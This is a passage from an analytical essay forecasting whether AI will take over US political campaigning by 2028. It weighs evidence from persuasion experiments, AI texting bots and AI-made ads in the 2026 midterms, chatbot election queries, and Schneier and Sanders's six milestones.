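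Human campaigners face the same difficulty. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact has "minimal persuasive effects" in general elections. Joshua Kalla, a member of their team, wrote that analysis with the political scientist David Broockman. Velez and colleagues also compare the effect of their hidden persuasion with the similarly small effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate.

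These results are evidence against Raskin's prediction that the side with more computing power will win. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that AI will do most of the campaign work. Campaigns have spent billions of dollars on advertisements with small effects, so a manager would have reason to use a bot that achieved the same effect more cheaply.

Voters' dislike of AI campaigners may also depend on the bot's purpose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, which found that people judge a chatbot's approach more harshly than a human's, also varied whether the campaign wanted to inform people or persuade them. People rated the openly persuasive approach worse on five of six measures in the United States and on all six in Britain. A campaign could avoid some of this dislike by offering to answer questions. It might lose little persuasive effect, because supplying information made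 AI persuasive in the experiments on opinion. However, voters might resent the conversation more if they later discovered its purpose, which the experiment didn't test.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first US elections in which campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns experimented with bots that hold text conversations with voters. The campaign approves the background material and tells the AI how to approach people. The AI can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

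One of the users was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and said using the bots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Sellers of such tools are more enthusiastic. Aaron Sheeks, the head of the AI company Akillion, calls his product "a trained AI employee" in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Others in the political texting business told NPR that campaign texts are a limited and annoying tool, and that AI won't improve them.

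At this scale, a small campaign can hardly check every reply. If a bot holds 5,000 conversations a day and sends four messages in each, reading one day's messages at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours, which is full-time work for seven people. The fact that campaigns let bots talk to voters without such checks is fairly strong evidence that they are willing to hand over work to AI, because a cautious industry might well have refused.

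Still, the reports from the midterms shouldn't change a forecast for 2028 much. A candidate like Parsi, who is likely to lose anyway, risks little by trying a new tool, whereas a presidential front-runner could lose the election over a scandalous message. If such reports are 1.5 times as likely when AI is on course to take over presidential campaigning as when it isn't, they raise a probability of 10% to about 14%.

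Researchers have measured advertising more carefully. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counts political ads made or altered with AI. The project had found 33 in May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the count reached 220 in mid-October. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put final total spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections.

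That growth rate is almost useless for forecasting 2028 spending, because it starts from only $50,000 in 2024 (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Another 3,000-fold increase would bring spending on AI advertisements to about $560 billion, many times total campaign spending.

AI's share of all campaign ad spending is more informative. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites the tracking firm AdImpact's estimate that the total had passed $10 billion by late October. *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) puts it at just over $7 billion at about the same time. By these figures, about 2–3% of the money went to ads with visible AI content.

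Most of that money presumably paid for television time and online placement, and little of it for AI. The 2028 spending forecast excludes advertising slots, so little of the $187 million would count towards it.

The Wesleyan figures could also greatly understate how much AI helps with advertising. The group relies on news reports, disclaimers and its staff noticing that a picture looks artificial, so it would usually miss an advertisement for which AI had written the script or chosen the audience. In September, 69% of the advertisements on its list had no disclaimer about AI. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a figure of more than 70% for campaign videos.

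### A race that one side declined to join

The two parties responded very differently to AI advertisements, although Harris and Raskin expected that a technology giving one side power would start a race. In September, Republican candidates and groups supporting them sponsored 80% of the advertisements on the Wesleyan list, and pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11%. Many Democrats attacked the practice instead of copying it. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an AI-made video of his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis. Talarico replied with an advertisement condemning such videos. Another of his advertisements, which accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centres, carried the label "Made by humans, not AI".

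Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements. We can't tell from the election results whether the advertisements helped or hurt, partly because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. To find out, a campaign would have to show the advertisements in randomly chosen areas and not in others.

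*Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers tended to prefer advertisements made by people. This is a little evidence that AI advertisements are still worse than human ones, but consumers' taste in advertisements is a poor guide to votes, since an attack ad can work on people who dislike watching it.

The Democrats' refusal also covered only part of campaigning. Parsi, a Democrat, used AI to text voters. Realistic AI images in advertisements give opponents something to complain about, while AI that drafts emails or answers texts is much harder to turn into an issue. Competition could therefore push campaigns to adopt AI quickly for less visible jobs, even if they keep it out of their advertisements.

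### Chatbots that no campaign controls

Voters also asked ordinary chatbots about the election. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ask about an election must be higher. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about the election, someone who had 50 conversations during the campaign would have about a 23% chance of raising the subject at least once. In practice, the same politically engaged people probably raise it repeatedly, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

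This counts towards Harari's "bigger role" only under some definitions. A chatbot that explains a candidate's tax policy does work that campaign staff and journalists used to do, but it doesn't do it for a campaign, so forecasts that count only campaigns' own work exclude it. Campaigns may still try to influence the answers, and Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about attempts to shape the sources that chatbots draw on.

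People kept the central jobs in the campaigns that these reports describe. Candidates and their teams decided whether to use AI, approved the material for the bots and answered for the results. Staff and volunteers still talked to voters in person, while AI handled conversations that the campaign would otherwise not have had. AI's share of campaign work can therefore rise a great deal without AI replacing anybody, which matters for forecasts about that share. Advertising counts alone aren't enough to calculate it. That would also require staff numbers, texting logs and software spending from the same campaigns.

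### Schneier and Sanders's six milestones

In 2023 Schneier and Sanders proposed six events that would show AI had changed politics. By December 2026, AI had come closest to the second and third.

1. Testimony under an AI's own name. The midterms provide no example, although AI could easily write the testimony. Few people have a reason to submit it in this form, because an official body would probably take it less seriously. The campaigns' bots go the other way and imitate the candidate's voice.
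2. A novel amendment written by AI. A Brazilian city has arguably gone further. In 2023 the council of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the councillor who proposed it revealed this only afterwards. It was a local law, not an amendment to a bill, and the councillor had told ChatGPT what he wanted.
3. Messages that outscore a consultant's. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments come close, since AI beat canvassers and debaters by clear margins over thousands of conversations. But they tested conversations and not poll-tested positions, and political consultants weren't among the experts. A direct comparison would be cheap and could take a few weeks.
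4. A party with an AI-written platform that wins elections. Takahiro Anno, whose avatar had answered voters' questions in Tokyo, founded a party called Team Mirai and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in 2025. The party uses AI to collect and sort ideas from the public. People founded it and are responsible for its platform, so it falls short of the milestone.
5. An AI that earns money by itself and donates it to a campaign. Nothing in the reports on the midterms fits this description. Donations from AI companies or their executives wouldn't count, because people decide to make them.
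6. A coordinated policy outcome in several jurisdictions. The midterms provide no example of this either. One company's bots worked for several campaigns, but each client had its own aims.

A strict judge could therefore say that AI has reached none of the six milestones, and a lenient one could say two. Schneier and Sanders thought in 2023 that the first three were nearly within reach. They seem to have been right about what AI would be able to do, but less right about whether anyone would demonstrate it publicly.

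### Which observations would settle the question?

The midterms and the experiments provide much better evidence on some conditions for AI to take over campaigning than on others. The table below splits AI's ability into persuasion, reaching voters and strategy because the evidence on each is so different. The presidential primaries in the first half of 2028 are the best opportunity for new evidence, because each party will have several large campaigns and the results will arrive months before the general election.

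| Condition | Evidence so far | Strength of the evidence | What would settle it before November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can persuade voters | AI beat canvassers and debaters by text, and got more people to sign petitions | Strong for paid participants, weak for real campaigns | A primary campaign randomly assigns voters to a bot, a human or no contact, then compares opinions and turnout |
| AI can get voters to talk | 0.9% of the people an advertisement reached wrote two messages to a chatbot | Moderate, and against a takeover | Logs from several primary campaigns that show how many voters reply and for how long |
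| AI can plan strategy | AI does well on many self-contained tasks and worse where success is hard to judge | Weak | Probably nothing, because a few elections can't separate good strategy from luck |
| AI is reliable enough | In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate than people and others far less | Weak | An independent audit of errors in a large sample of unchecked conversations |
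| The cost is acceptable | About $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, and between $7 and $100 for ordinary advertisements | Weak, because the figures depend on guesses about real-life effects | The cost of each extra vote in a randomised field trial |
| The law permits it | Most state laws only require labels on advertisements, and federal law doesn't regulate deepfake advertisements | Strong for now | A new law on campaign bots, or none by the summer of 2028 |
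| Voters accept it | People judge AI outreach more harshly but say they are as willing to talk to it | Moderate | Replies and requests to stop, compared between bots that identify themselves as AI and human texters |
| Campaigns let AI do most of the work | Texting bots are spreading, and visible AI content appears in 2–3% of advertising by value | Strong for some use, weak for most of the work | The leading campaigns' staff lists, software payments and texting logs in the summer of 2028 |
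| Campaigns let AI make the main decisions | In the midterm reports, people decided how to use AI | Weak, and against a takeover | Senior staff of a leading campaign confirm on the record that AI sets its budget or chooses its target states |
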